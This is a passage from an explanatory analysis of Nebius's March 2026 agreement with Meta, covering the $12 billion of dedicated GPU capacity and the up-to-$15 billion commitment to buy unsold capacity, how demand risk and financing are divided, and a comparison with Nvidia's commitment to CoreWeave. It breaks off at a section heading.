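# The Nebius–Meta agreement of March 2026: how its two parts divide risk and support financing

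## Nebius, Meta and the business of renting AI computing capacity

Nebius Group is an Amsterdam-based cloud company, listed on the US stock exchange Nasdaq, that rents out computing capacity for artificial intelligence. On 16 March 2026 it announced an agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worth up to about $27 billion over five years. The agreement has two parts, as The Next Web reported in *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026). Nebius will supply $12 billion of capacity reserved for Meta, starting in early 2027. Meta has also committed to buy, for up to $15 billion, the capacity that Nebius does not sell to other customers in certain other clusters (large groups of AI chips linked to work on one task). The full contract is not public.

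How Nebius spends and earns its money helps explain why it would ask a customer to promise to buy computing capacity that it can't sell to others.

### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius was formerly Yandex NV, the parent company of the Russian search engine. It sold its Russian business in July 2024 and kept its cloud and data centre operations abroad. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in February 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and resumed it in October 2024. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex in the 1990s, is its chief executive.

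Nebius had $2.4 billion of cash, almost no debt, and about $850 million of property and equipment at the end of 2024, according to the accounts it published in February 2026. By the end of 2025, property and equipment had grown to $5.6 billion. The group also owns Avride, which develops self-driving vehicles, and TripleTen, which retrains people for technology jobs, but both are much smaller than the AI business.

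### Spending first, earning later

Nebius, like CoreWeave, is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out computing capacity for AI. Neoclouds sell time on GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models, usually with the software and support needed to use them at scale.

Before it can sell that time, Nebius has to secure electricity, build or lease a data centre, and buy the chips. Andrey Korolenko, a Nebius executive, said on the company's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that after the power is connected, Nebius still has to commission the data centre, build the network and clusters, install its software platform and bring customers on board before revenue comes in. These steps take a few months, and sometimes longer with a new generation of GPUs. Customers then pay rent over several years.

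In 2025, Nebius spent $4.07 billion on equipment, property and intangible assets, almost eight times its revenue of $530 million. The direct cost of providing the service, before depreciation, was 31% of revenue. Depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its years of use, was 76%. After research, sales and administrative costs, Nebius had an operating loss of $596 million. It still reported a $29 million profit from continuing operations, but only because it had marked up the value of its shares in other companies by $599 million.

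In 2025 Nebius raised $4.16 billion from convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares, and $1.15 billion from selling shares. Neoclouds typically pay for most of their infrastructure with loans and equity because they lack the cash to buy the hardware upfront, as SiliconANGLE noted in *Nebius secures $27B AI infrastructure commitment from Meta Platforms* (2026).

The success of the business depends on how quickly a cluster earns back its price. According to Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)*, Nebius' contracts have historically done this in two to three years, and the new deals of mid-2026 should take a little under two. Earnings after that point, less interest and running costs, are profit. A good part of the return therefore comes in the later years of the equipment's life, which Nebius knows least about when it orders the chips.

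### Demand risk

That uncertainty is called demand risk, the risk that capacity, once built, will attract too few buyers or sell for less than expected. Both can happen at once, and because most of a neocloud's costs are fixed, a drop in sales reduces profit by a larger percentage.

A hypothetical cluster costs $1 billion, rents for $500 million a year when full, and costs $100 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in 1,000 ÷ (500 − 100) = 2.5 years. If a fifth of it stands empty and the rent on the rest drops by a fifth, income falls to 500 × 0.8 × 0.8 = $320 million a year. With the same running costs, $220 million a year is left over, and payback takes about four and a half years. A 36% fall in income therefore lengthens the payback period by about 80%. By the end of that longer period, customers may well prefer newer chips. Nvidia, which makes the GPUs that Nebius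 rents out, is already following its Blackwell generation with Vera Rubin.

Data centre leases create the same problem over a longer period. In early 2026 Nebius had signed leases that had not yet begun, with about $9.9 billion of future payments and an average term of 11 years, according to a summary of its filings by 24/7 Wall St. Even with a five-year customer contract, Nebius would still have to find a customer for the remaining six years of an average lease.

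Volozh told investors on the call that Nebius' model was "to build capacity in advance, but not to presell it in advance". This is riskier than building only what customers have already ordered. A company that holds unsold capacity gains when prices rise, as they did in 2026, and loses when they fall. The policy has looked good so far, but it has not yet been through a slump.

### Three ways to sell the same capacity

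Volozh divided Nebius's sales into three kinds on the same call. How much demand risk Nebius keeps depends on how long its customers sign up for, because it describes its business as take-or-pay, where customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

The shortest rentals last up to six months. They suit a customer that needs a large cluster for one job, such as the final training run before a model's release, and will pay more for speed. In mid-2026, the prices under negotiation for these rentals were about double those of longer deals per megawatt of power. Nebius was only starting to sell large clusters this way. Such rentals earn it the most per month, but the income is the least certain because Nebius must find a new tenant several times before it recovers the cost of the hardware.

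Nebius calls contracts of one to three years with AI companies its core business. Four such deals in the second quarter of 2026 averaged more than $1 billion each, with customers including the model developers Reflection and Cohere. The customers also agreed to make prepayments, before the capacity is delivered, that cover 50% to 60% of the related capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and GPUs). With half the cost already paid, an early end to demand would do Nebius much less harm. But a young AI company can run out of money and be unable to meet its take-or-pay commitment.

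Long contracts with investment-grade customers, whose credit ratings indicate a low risk of default, largely address that worry. The contracts with Microsoft and Meta run for five years, well beyond the usual payback period. Volozh justified these contracts by their use in raising money rather than by their price, saying they "help us to finance our build-out faster and more efficiently". A lender who doubts that Nebius will always find customers may still be confident that Microsoft will pay its bills. In return, Nebius gives up the chance to resell the capacity to a higher bidder if prices rise during the contract.

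The three kinds therefore compete for the same chips. Volozh said Nebius could have sold its entire 2027 capacity on one-to-three-year terms but chose to keep some for short rentals. A company without long contracts would find that choice harder to defend to its lenders.

### Why Meta rents as well as builds

Meta is itself one of the world's largest builders of data centres. In October 2026 it forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier.

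Meta also rents computing capacity. In its January outlook for 2026, it expected infrastructure to account for most of the growth in its expenses, and it listed "third-party cloud spend" first among the infrastructure items. The previous autumn, its chief financial officer had said that the largest driver of expenses would be computing, both in Meta's own data centres and in other companies' clouds, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*.

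Meta most likely rents capacity from Nebius because renting is faster than building. Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* reports that when Meta first signed with Nebius, in November 2025, Nebius expected to have the capacity running within three months and said it had to limit the contract to what it had available. Meta could hardly have built a new data centre of its own in that time. Dedicated AI data centres are also scarce across the industry, according to Kataria (2026), in *Nebius surges on AI demand as revenues set to multiply*, so a buyer that wants more computing soon has reason to rent it from a company that has already secured the power and the chips.

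Renting may also ease the strain on Meta's cash, though this is an inference from its accounts. A company that rents GPUs can spread much of the cost over the years it uses them, instead of paying at the start as it would if it built its own capacity. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Gerut reported, so the timing of payments matters even for a company of its size.

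Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, gave SiliconANGLE another explanation. He said Nebius provides Meta with computing capacity inside the European Union, where rules on storing and processing data are tightening. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Nebius announced only that the dedicated capacity would be in "multiple locations", and the two largest campuses it was developing in mid-2026 were in Missouri and Pennsylvania.

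### The two earlier contracts

Nebius had signed two long contracts of this kind before March 2026. The first was an agreement with Microsoft dated 8 September 2025, under which Nebius provides dedicated GPU capacity at a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, for five years. The contract is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, and Microsoft can add services or capacity that would bring the total to about $19.4 billion, according to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator.

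Spread evenly over five years, the $17.4 billion contract would bring Nebius about $3.5 billion a year, more than six times its 2025 revenue. Volozh presented the contract as support for the core business rather than a replacement for it. In the announcement, Nebius (2025) called the terms attractive but put more weight on how the deal would help its ordinary cloud service grow in 2026 and beyond.

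Nebius (2025) announced the contract with Meta two months later, on 11 November, and valued it at about $3 billion over five years. The contract is much smaller than Microsoft's, but it averages about $600 million a year, which is also more than Nebius earned from all its customers in 2025. MarketBeat reported that by February 2026 Nebius had delivered all of the capacity for Meta, while it was still delivering Microsoft's in stages and would reach the full yearly revenue from that contract only in 2027.

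These two contracts had reduced Nebius's demand risk somewhat but made it dependent on two very large customers. The March agreement, with one of them, increased that dependence.

### The size of Nebius when it signed

Nebius's revenue in 2025 was $530 million, nearly six times its 2024 revenue. Saifutdinova reported that its annualized revenue, which projects the most recent sales over a full year, had reached $1.25 billion by the end of December, above the company's forecast of $900 million to $1.1 billion.

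In February 2026, a month before the Meta agreement, Nebius expected capital expenditure of $16 billion to $20 billion for the year, at least thirty times its 2025 revenue. According to MarketBeat, management expected to cover 60% or more of the spending from cash flow. That left up to 40% of the total ($6.4 billion to $8 billion) to find elsewhere, about twice the $3.7 billion Nebius held in cash.

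Much of the 60% would have to come from customers paying in advance, because a company with half a billion dollars of revenue does not ordinarily generate $10 billion of cash in a year. BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* reports that this had happened in the last quarter of 2025, when upfront payments under long-term agreements lifted Nebius's operating cash flow to $834 million, on revenue of $228 million. The budget therefore depended partly on contracts that Nebius had not yet signed or delivered.

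Nebius has grown since it reached the agreement with Meta in March 2026. By November it expected to spend about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue of $981 million was well above its revenue for the whole of 2025. At the time of the agreement, the dedicated part alone was set to bring in an average of $2.4 billion a year, close to double the company's annualized revenue.

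## The $12 billion of dedicated capacity

Nebius disclosed the deal's legal form in a Form 6-K dated 16 March 2026. Its subsidiary Nebius, Inc. had signed an Infrastructure Service Agreement with Meta Platforms, Inc. on 13 March. The agreement governs a series of orders, which are separate purchase contracts, each with its own capacity, price and five-year term. The dedicated orders cover the $12 billion of reserved capacity, and a separate order covers the backstop, Meta's commitment to buy what Nebius can't sell to others.

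### A main agreement and separate orders

Large customers often buy computing through a main agreement and separate orders. The main agreement sets the terms common to every purchase, such as liability and the grounds for ending the contract. Each order adds the site, capacity, start date and price. This lets Nebius and Meta open one site while another is still under construction, and add orders later without negotiating everything again. Separate orders also give a lender a distinct set of payments to lend against.

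The structure can also limit the effect of a failure at one site. If Nebius never finished that site, Meta might cancel its order there and keep the rest. But some main agreements include a cross-default clause, which lets the customer end all orders after a serious breach of one. Nebius has not disclosed whether Meta has this right. If Meta does, a serious breach at one site could put the whole $12 billion at risk.

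The $12 billion of dedicated capacity is the firmer part of the headline figure. Nebius (2026) valued the whole agreement at "up to approximately $27 billion", but the "up to" comes from the backstop. Nebius and its law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), both stated the $12 billion without that qualification.

Nebius's backlog also suggests that the company counts the $12 billion as contracted revenue and leaves out the $15 billion. At the end of June 2026, Nebius had about $37.5 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). The Microsoft contract, the first Meta contract and the $12 billion of dedicated capacity come to $32.4 billion before subtracting revenue already earned. The four large deals of the second quarter add more than $4 billion, which brings the total close to the reported backlog.

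### What Meta will receive

Nebius will deliver the dedicated capacity at several locations, in tranches with their own delivery dates, starting in early 2027. The $12 billion pays for storage and connectivity as well as GPUs, because Meta needs to move large amounts of data to and from the chips when it trains models.

Nebius did not give the capacity in megawatts, the usual measure of a data centre's size, but its later prices allow a rough estimate. ServerNews reports that contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt. At $25 million, Meta's $2.4 billion a year would pay for 96 megawatts. Meta probably pays less per megawatt, because it signed before much of the year's rise in prices and committed for longer. At half the $25 million price, the same money would pay for 192 megawatts.

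### When the revenue arrives

Nebius will earn the average of $2.4 billion a year only while every tranche is running. Revenue will be lower at the start, before the last tranches are ready, and will continue at a lower level after the first ones expire.

Suppose Nebius delivers four equal tranches, at the start of January, April, July and October 2027. Each is worth $3 billion, or $600 million a year for five years. The table shows revenue by calendar year if every tranche is on time and if every tranche is three months late. The dates and sizes are invented, and the late case assumes that each five-year term begins on delivery.

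| Year | On time | Three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2028 to 2031, each year | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2032 | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $12 billion | $12 billion |

Even if delivered on time, the dedicated capacity would bring in $1.5 billion in 2027, about an eighth of the $12 billion to $13 billion of revenue Nebius forecasts for that year. A three-month delay would move $600 million from 2027 to 2032. Nebius would still earn the full $12 billion, but it would have to pay for the equipment and the building in the meantime.

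This assumes that the five-year term starts on delivery. If the orders ended on fixed dates instead, three months of lateness would cost Nebius that $600 million for good, or 5% of the contract. Starting the term on delivery is the more natural reading of an order with its own term, but Nebius has not published the clause.

### Vera Rubin

The dedicated clusters will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. It combines a new GPU (Rubin), a new CPU (Vera) and new networking chips. Nvidia sells them together in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The largest Blackwell racks have the same number of each, so the changes are mostly in what each chip can do and how quickly the chips exchange data.

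Memory speed is one of the larger changes. To generate text, a GPU must repeatedly read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and the memory's speed often limits how much text the GPU can produce. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin GPU reads from memory at about 22 terabytes a second, against about 8 for Blackwell. The links between GPUs in a rack are also twice as fast as Blackwell's, which helps when a model is too large for one GPU.

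Nvidia claimed in January 2026 that these changes could cut the cost of generating text by up to 90%. It also said that training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, could take a quarter as many GPUs. Both figures are the manufacturer's best cases, and Meta's gain will depend on its own models. Still, a buyer that can't get enough electricity has good reason to want chips that do more work per megawatt.

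Meta probably also received early access to the chips in return for the backstop. Nebius called the project "one of the first large-scale deployments" of the platform, and said that Meta made its additional purchase commitment "in connection with access to" that platform.

Being early is a disadvantage for Nebius because it has to make a new system work on a large scale before many others have done so. Blackwell, for example, had a design flaw that reduced the number of usable chips Nvidia could produce, which the company had to correct in 2024. Korolenko's warning that a new generation of GPUs can take longer to bring into service applies to Meta's first tranches.

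Nvidia said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production and that its partners would have systems in the second half of the year. It named Nebius as one of the first cloud companies that would offer them. On that schedule, Nebius would have at most a little over half a year between the first shipments from Nvidia's partners and its own first delivery to Meta.

Nebius's spending is consistent with a large build-up of equipment at the end of 2026. It spent $15.43 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the first nine months, according to ServerNews. Its $27 billion budget for the year leaves roughly $11.6 billion for the last quarter, more than it spent in any earlier quarter. Some of this is presumably for Vera Rubin systems, including Meta's. But the total also covers buildings and other customers' clusters, so it can't show how many Rubin racks had reached Nebius.

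### If Nebius delivers late or the service fails

In its March 2026 filing, Nebius listed several protections without giving numbers. The agreement sets service levels, which are minimum standards for how well the capacity must work. It also lowers the monthly fees if Nebius delivers late, grants termination rights, and limits the damages the parties can owe each other.

How long the fee reduction lasts matters more than its size. In the example above, each tranche earns $50 million a month. If a late delivery cut the fee by 5% for three months, Nebius would lose only $7.5 million. If the same cut lasted all 60 months, Nebius would lose $150 million, or three months' rent, which could take a noticeable part of the profit on the tranche.

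Termination is a greater danger, and the first Meta contract is a partial guide to how it might work. Nebius disclosed in a November 2025 filing that Meta could cancel a tranche that was still late after a grace period. The delay alone did not let Meta cancel tranches that were already running.

Meta probably has a similar right under the 2026 agreement, though this is an inference. The same two groups signed both contracts within about four months, for the same kind of service, and the 2026 filing mentions both late delivery and termination. Morgan Lewis advised Nebius on both, which makes it more likely that the second contract reused terms from the first. (The firm dates its work on the earlier contract to December 2025, after Nebius had announced it, but gives the same value, so it almost certainly means the same deal.)

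The grace period could well be different. In March 2026 Nebius was promising a new platform at several sites, with the first delivery most of a year away, whereas in November 2025 it had promised capacity within about three months. The longer timeline gave Nebius reason to ask for more time, though Meta had reason to refuse because it was paying for early access.

Meta's promise to pay for dedicated capacity depends on Nebius delivering it on time. A right to cancel late capacity would be worth most to Meta if rents had fallen. Suppose a tranche is late beyond its grace period and similar capacity has become 30% cheaper elsewhere. Meta could cancel and rent the cheaper capacity, or threaten to cancel unless Nebius lowered its price. If Meta cancelled, Nebius would have a new cluster and no tenant in a weak market. If rents had risen instead, Meta would probably accept the late tranche at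 the old price, and if it did cancel, Nebius could rent the cluster to someone else for more.

### The delays of November 2026

In November 2026 Nebius disclosed that some capacity in data centres owned by other companies would come online in the first half of 2027, later than planned. ServerNews reported that the delayed capacity included later phases of Nebius's New Jersey project, and management stressed that the related customer contracts remained in force. Nebius also expected its 2026 revenue to be at the lower end of its $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion forecast.

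The New Jersey delay seems to involve Microsoft, whose contract with Nebius is for capacity at Vineland in that state. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had said shortly before that delays at neocloud suppliers had kept the company's spending on AI infrastructure below expectations, and Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

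No public evidence shows that any Meta tranche is late. Nebius delivered everything under the first Meta contract by February 2026, so a delay could affect only the new dedicated orders. ServerNews's account of the November results does not mention Meta and names only the New Jersey project as delayed.

The timing is slightly reassuring too, because capacity that slipped into the first half of 2027 was presumably due in 2026, before Meta's first tranche. But Nebius needs a few months to turn a powered building into a working cluster, so it could have needed a building due in late 2026 for a delivery to Meta in early 2027. Nebius has not named Meta's locations, so outsiders can't check whether any of them are among the delayed sites.

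Management's assurance about the contracts doesn't settle the matter either, because a contract can remain in force while the customer pays a lower fee for late capacity or while a grace period is running. The first test of the dedicated orders is whether Nebius delivers Meta's first tranche in early 2027.

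## The commitment to buy up to $15 billion of unsold capacity

Meta's payments for the dedicated capacity depend mostly on whether Nebius delivers it. Its payments under the backstop also depend on how much of the covered capacity Nebius's other customers take. Meta owes nothing under the backstop if they take all of it and could owe $15 billion if they take none.

### How the order works

The agreement limits Meta's commitment to capacity in specified GPU clusters, which Nebius called "upcoming" in its announcement. Meta does not have to rent idle GPUs that Nebius has elsewhere.

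Nebius builds the clusters and offers the capacity to other cloud customers. It described this to investors as its "current intention", which is not a commitment.

According to Nebius's March filing, Meta must then buy any capacity that remains unsold, until five years after that capacity's initial deployment.

The five years therefore start when Nebius deploys the capacity, not when Meta begins to pay. If Meta takes over a group of GPUs one year after deployment, it pays for the remaining four years. After the five years, Nebius has to find tenants without Meta's commitment to buy unsold capacity.

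Each block of capacity has its own five-year period. If Nebius opens one cluster in January 2027 and another in January 2028, Meta's obligation would end in January 2032 for the first and January 2033 for the second. Nebius described the whole commitment in its announcement as covering "a five-year period", which is correct for a single block but too short when blocks open at different times.

Nebius did not define deployment in the filing. The term could refer to the day the chips are in place or the day a customer can first use them. Korolenko's account of the work in between suggests that these can be months apart. For capacity worth $3 billion a year, each month of that gap would reduce the maximum Meta could owe by $250 million.

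The protections against late delivery and poor service that cover the dedicated capacity also apply here, because Nebius described them as terms of the agreement and its orders generally. Meta has therefore promised to buy working capacity, and it might well be able to refuse a cluster that had no customers because it was a year late or kept breaking down.

### Who has the choice

Under the backstop, Meta must buy the capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to other customers, up to $15 billion, and has no claim on capacity they have bought. Several accounts of the deal call the $15 billion an option, which is accurate only from Nebius's side. An option is a right to buy or sell something without a duty to do so, such as Microsoft's right to add capacity under its own contract with Nebius.

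Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, said on the company's May 2026 earnings call that Nebius could "at our discretion" allocate the capacity to Meta or sell it to cloud customers, and that Meta had committed to buy it "at our option" (MarketBeat, *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In financial terms, Nebius holds a put option, the right to sell something on agreed terms to a party that has to buy it.

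The Miami Herald's *Nebius CEO raised its 2026 capex guidance* (2026) used the phrase "$15 billion option" but correctly explained that Nebius chooses the buyer and Meta must buy the rest. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) was more misleading. Its opening paragraphs reported that Meta had committed to buying up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius was building for third-party customers, but didn't mention that Meta buys only what those customers leave, so a reader could easily mistake the commitment for a second firm order.

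If Nebius delivers everything, Meta's bill under the agreement can range from $12 billion to $27 billion. Nebius's revenue from the same clusters can exceed $27 billion, and Boroditsky said it should in a strong market. The extra money would come from other customers paying higher prices than Meta's.

Boroditsky's account differs slightly from the filing, in which Nebius wrote that the order gives Meta "access to any unsold capacity" and that Meta must buy any capacity Nebius has not sold. Read literally, the filing means that unsold capacity passes to Meta automatically, but on Boroditsky's account this happens only if Nebius chooses.

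The difference would matter if Nebius wanted to leave some GPUs idle for a few weeks while waiting for a better-paying short-term customer. If Meta has a right to unsold capacity, it could claim GPUs in the specified clusters before that customer arrived. Boroditsky was answering a question about this order, so his account is probably close to right. But he was summarizing the contract for investors, and its wording would govern in a dispute.

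### What Meta would pay

Meta's bill can be worked out block by block, where a block is a group of GPUs that Nebius deployed on the same day and that passes to Meta on the same day. For each block, multiply the yearly price by the number of years left in its five-year period. The bill is the sum of these amounts, up to $15 billion:

Meta's bill = the smaller of $15 billion and (p₁ × t₁ + p₂ × t₂ + …)

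Here p₁ is what Meta pays per year for the first block, and t₁ is the number of years left when Meta takes it over. The formula assumes that Meta keeps each block until its period ends, as the filing suggests.

If capacity worth $3 billion a year at Meta's price were all deployed on the same day, it would be worth exactly $15 billion over five years.

| What happens | Calculation | Meta's bill |
|---|---|---|
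| Other customers take everything for five years | $3 billion × 0 | $0 |
| Other customers never take any of it | $3 billion × 5 | $15 billion |
| Other customers never take 40% of it | 40% × $3 billion × 5 | $6 billion |
| Everything is unsold for six months, then passes to Meta | $3 billion × 4.5 | $13.5 billion |

In the last case, Nebius loses $1.5 billion, because Meta's period is not extended to cover the idle months. This gives Nebius a reason not to wait too long for a better customer. If it could hand the capacity to Meta on the first day, it would earn $15 billion. To earn as much after six idle months, it would need a customer paying $3.33 billion a year for the remaining four and a half years, or 11% more than Meta. After an idle year, the customer would have to pay 25% more than Meta.

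The calculation works the same way when Nebius deploys clusters at different times. Suppose it deploys one cluster in January 2027 and another in January 2028, each worth $1.5 billion a year, and both pass to Meta in July 2028. The older cluster has three and a half years left and the newer one has four and a half. Meta would owe 1.5 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 4.5 = $12 billion.

The $15 billion limit makes no difference in these examples, but it could if the specified clusters are larger. Suppose their capacity is worth $4 billion a year at Meta's price, or $20 billion over five years. If half of it never sold to others, Meta would buy that half for $10 billion. If none of it sold, Meta would buy $15 billion of it, leaving Nebius with the other $5 billion unsold.

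Nebius described the $15 billion as the order's "potential total contract value", which could mean either the value of all the specified capacity or a limit on purchases from a larger amount. Boroditsky described "another $15 billion of additional capacity" that Nebius could sell to Meta or to other customers. That fits the first, simpler reading, in which Meta would buy all the capacity in the specified clusters if nobody else wanted it.

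### Capacity that other customers give back

The case is harder if Nebius finds customers at first but loses them later. Suppose other customers rent the whole $3 billion a year of capacity for the first two of the five years and then leave. If the returned capacity counts as unsold, Meta owes $9 billion for the remaining three years. If it does not count, because Nebius already sold it once, Meta owes nothing.

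This is likely to come up often, because Nebius's ordinary contracts last three years at most and almost any cluster it sells in the usual way will need a new tenant before Meta's obligation ends. The table shows what Meta would pay if all the capacity became vacant after a single contract and nobody else rented it.

| Length of the other customer's contract | Returned capacity counts as unsold | Returned capacity does not count |
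|---|---|---|
| Six months | $13.5 billion | $0 |
| One year | $12 billion | $0 |
| Two years | $9 billion | $0 |
| Three years | $6 billion | $0 |

The filing's wording gives some support to the view that returned capacity counts. Meta must buy for "the remainder" of the five years, which is a natural phrase if capacity can pass to Meta at any time in that period. If Meta had to take only capacity that had never had a customer, most transfers would presumably come soon after deployment, and the remainder would usually be close to the full five years. The period also starts when the capacity was "initially deployed", and "initially" makes more sense if someone else may have used the GPUs before Meta.

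Boroditsky's explanation also suggests that the commitment continues after the first sale. He said that Meta had committed to buy any capacity in these clusters, up to $15 billion, "during the entire five-year contract".

Some evidence also supports the narrower reading. In ordinary English, a cluster rented to a customer for two years counts as sold. "The remainder" could allow for the weeks or months that Nebius spends looking for a cluster's first customer. Boroditsky also said that Nebius could choose between Meta and other customers "as it comes online", which could describe a single choice when each cluster opens.

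The broader reading fits the published wording somewhat better, but that wording is a short summary and does not settle the question. The contract's terms could also fall between the two readings. For example, Meta might have to accept returned capacity only if at least two years remained, or only once for each cluster. The contract might also treat a customer that goes bankrupt differently from one whose contract ends.

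The two readings would give Nebius good reason to sell the capacity differently. Suppose a customer offers twice Meta's price for the whole cluster for six months. Nebius would earn $3 billion from the rental. If returned capacity counts, it could then pass the cluster to Meta for another $13.5 billion, or $16.5 billion in total. If returned capacity does not count, Nebius would be giving up a sure $15 billion from Meta for $3 billion and whatever it could earn afterwards. It would then do better to find a customer willing to sign for most of the five years, or to give the cluster to Meta at the start.

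### Terms missing from the March filing

Nebius did not give Meta's price in the filing. The parties must have had a price or a pricing formula in mind, because they could hardly have valued the order without one. Boroditsky's comments suggest that in May 2026 the price was below what other customers would pay, since he expected to sell them the capacity "at potentially higher market prices". He did not say how much higher, and he did not confirm the questioner's suggestion that the order guaranteed Nebius "a set attractive margin".

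The price also affects how much capacity $15 billion would buy. If the $15 billion is spread evenly over five years, scaling up the rough estimate for the dedicated capacity gives 120 to 240 megawatts for the backstop. Nebius plans to build more than one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of new capacity in 2027. Even the higher figure equals about a quarter of that, so Nebius would still have to find customers for most of what it builds.

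Nebius also did not name the clusters, their locations or their chips. The agreement gives Meta access to Vera Rubin, but the clusters under the backstop may not all use that platform. It is unclear whether Nebius could substitute another cluster if one on the list were late. Without that right, a long construction delay would leave Nebius with less than the full $15 billion of protection.

Nebius may have some control over which of its clusters end up unsold. Korolenko said on the second-quarter call that the vast majority of Nebius's contracts are cloud contracts, under which it can serve the customer from different sites within a region.

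The backstop could give Nebius a reason to fill uncovered clusters first. If Nebius had two identical clusters in one region, only one of them covered, and enough customers to fill one, it would earn nothing from the second cluster if it put those customers in the covered one. If it used the uncovered cluster instead, Meta would have to rent the empty one. A careful buyer would want a rule against this, but whether Meta obtained one is not public.

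The contract might require Nebius to make reasonable efforts to sell the capacity to others before turning to Meta, or to market it for a minimum period, or it might require nothing. If Boroditsky's phrase "at our discretion" describes the contract accurately, Nebius could sell Meta the whole $15 billion of capacity on the first day without approaching anyone else. The backstop would then be close to a firm sale that Nebius could cancel whenever it found a better customer.

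It is also unclear whether Nebius may refuse a low outside offer and give the capacity to Meta instead. If it may, Meta's price acts as a minimum, which would be very valuable if rents fell. If it must accept any genuine offer, the backstop protects it against unsold capacity but not against low prices. Boroditsky's account again favours Nebius, because it suggests that the company can choose its buyer and so does not have to take the lower price.

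The notice period could cost Nebius money. Meta would need some warning before taking over a large cluster, at least to plan the work it would run there. If Nebius could give notice only after deployment, and Meta then had 90 days before it began to pay, the capacity in the example would earn nothing for three months, a loss of $750 million. If Nebius could give notice during construction, it might lose nothing. But it would then have to decide earlier whether to sell the capacity to Meta, and Boroditsky said in the summer that Nebius had started selling capacity closer to deployment because this brought better prices.

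The contract also needs a way to measure what is unsold. Boroditsky said that Nebius keeps some capacity for self-service customers, whose use may vary from day to day. If they use a group of GPUs for two-thirds of the hours in a month, the contract has to specify whether the idle hours count as unsold. It may also set the smallest block of capacity that Meta must accept. A few hundred spare GPUs scattered among other customers' machines would be much less useful to Meta than the same number linked together, particularly for training a large model.

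Most of these terms would matter little while demand for GPUs exceeded supply. If demand weakened, they would determine how much of the $15 billion Nebius could collect.

### Nvidia's similar promise to CoreWeave

The closest precedent is a commitment that Nvidia made to CoreWeave, another neocloud, in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported, citing CoreWeave's regulatory filing, that Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use until April 2032. Bloomberg Law said the deal was first announced in April 2023, but that date probably refers to an earlier main agreement between the companies, since the $6.3 billion order became public only in 2025.

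Two months later, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, described the terms more precisely in the company's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that CoreWeave reserves the capacity for Nvidia but may interrupt Nvidia's use and resell the capacity to others. Any capacity it does not resell stays committed to Nvidia, and CoreWeave records revenue for it. The commitment therefore covers only capacity already reserved for Nvidia, not every idle GPU that CoreWeave owns.

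Nvidia is the customer from the beginning, though others can take its place, whereas Meta's order covers only the capacity that other customers leave. The two deals' results differ little if outside customers rent all the capacity or none of it.

They can differ a good deal in between. In the example where $3 billion a year of capacity is unsold for six months, Meta's bill falls to $13.5 billion. By Agrawal's description, Nvidia would already be the customer during those six months, so the same capacity would earn the full $15 billion. Where other customers leave after two years, the capacity would apparently go back to Nvidia, which would owe $9 billion for the remaining three years.

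CoreWeave could then replace Nvidia again. If a new customer wanted the capacity for the last two years, Nvidia would pay only for the year in between, or $3 billion. Nebius probably can't replace Meta this way, because Meta buys the capacity for the whole remainder of the five years. Boroditsky described an option that lasts throughout the contract, which might include a right to take capacity back, though he did not mention one. If Nebius has that right, the formula above gives the most Meta could owe for each block.

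Nvidia's promise offers some support for the view that Meta must accept returned capacity. Nvidia made it only six months before the Meta agreement, so Nebius could cite it as a precedent in negotiations. But the Meta agreement has a different structure, and its terms for returned capacity may differ too.

Nvidia's commitment is also smaller. Spread evenly from September 2025 to April 2032, $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year, about a third of the yearly amount in the Meta example. It has a single end date, so if CoreWeave added capacity to the order in April 2030, Nvidia would cover it for two years. Under Meta's commitment, a new five-year term starts with each new block in the specified clusters.

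The two buyers also have different relationships with the companies they support. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares, so it gains in other ways when CoreWeave grows. Agrawal said the contract let CoreWeave serve smaller customers, such as young AI companies that want shorter contracts and can pay less upfront, without risking idle capacity. Nebius hopes to use Meta's commitment similarly, to support sales to its ordinary cloud customers.

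CoreWeave and Nebius seem to report these commitments differently. CoreWeave includes the Nvidia contract in its revenue backlog, which exceeded $55 billion in November 2025. It leaves most of the contract out of its remaining performance obligations, an accounting measure of contracted revenue still to come, because the rules require it to exclude the amount it expects to resell to other customers. Nebius appears to leave Meta's $15 billion out of its backlog, so comparing the two backlogs would require removing the Nvidia contract from CoreWeave's figure.

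## How the risk of weak demand is divided

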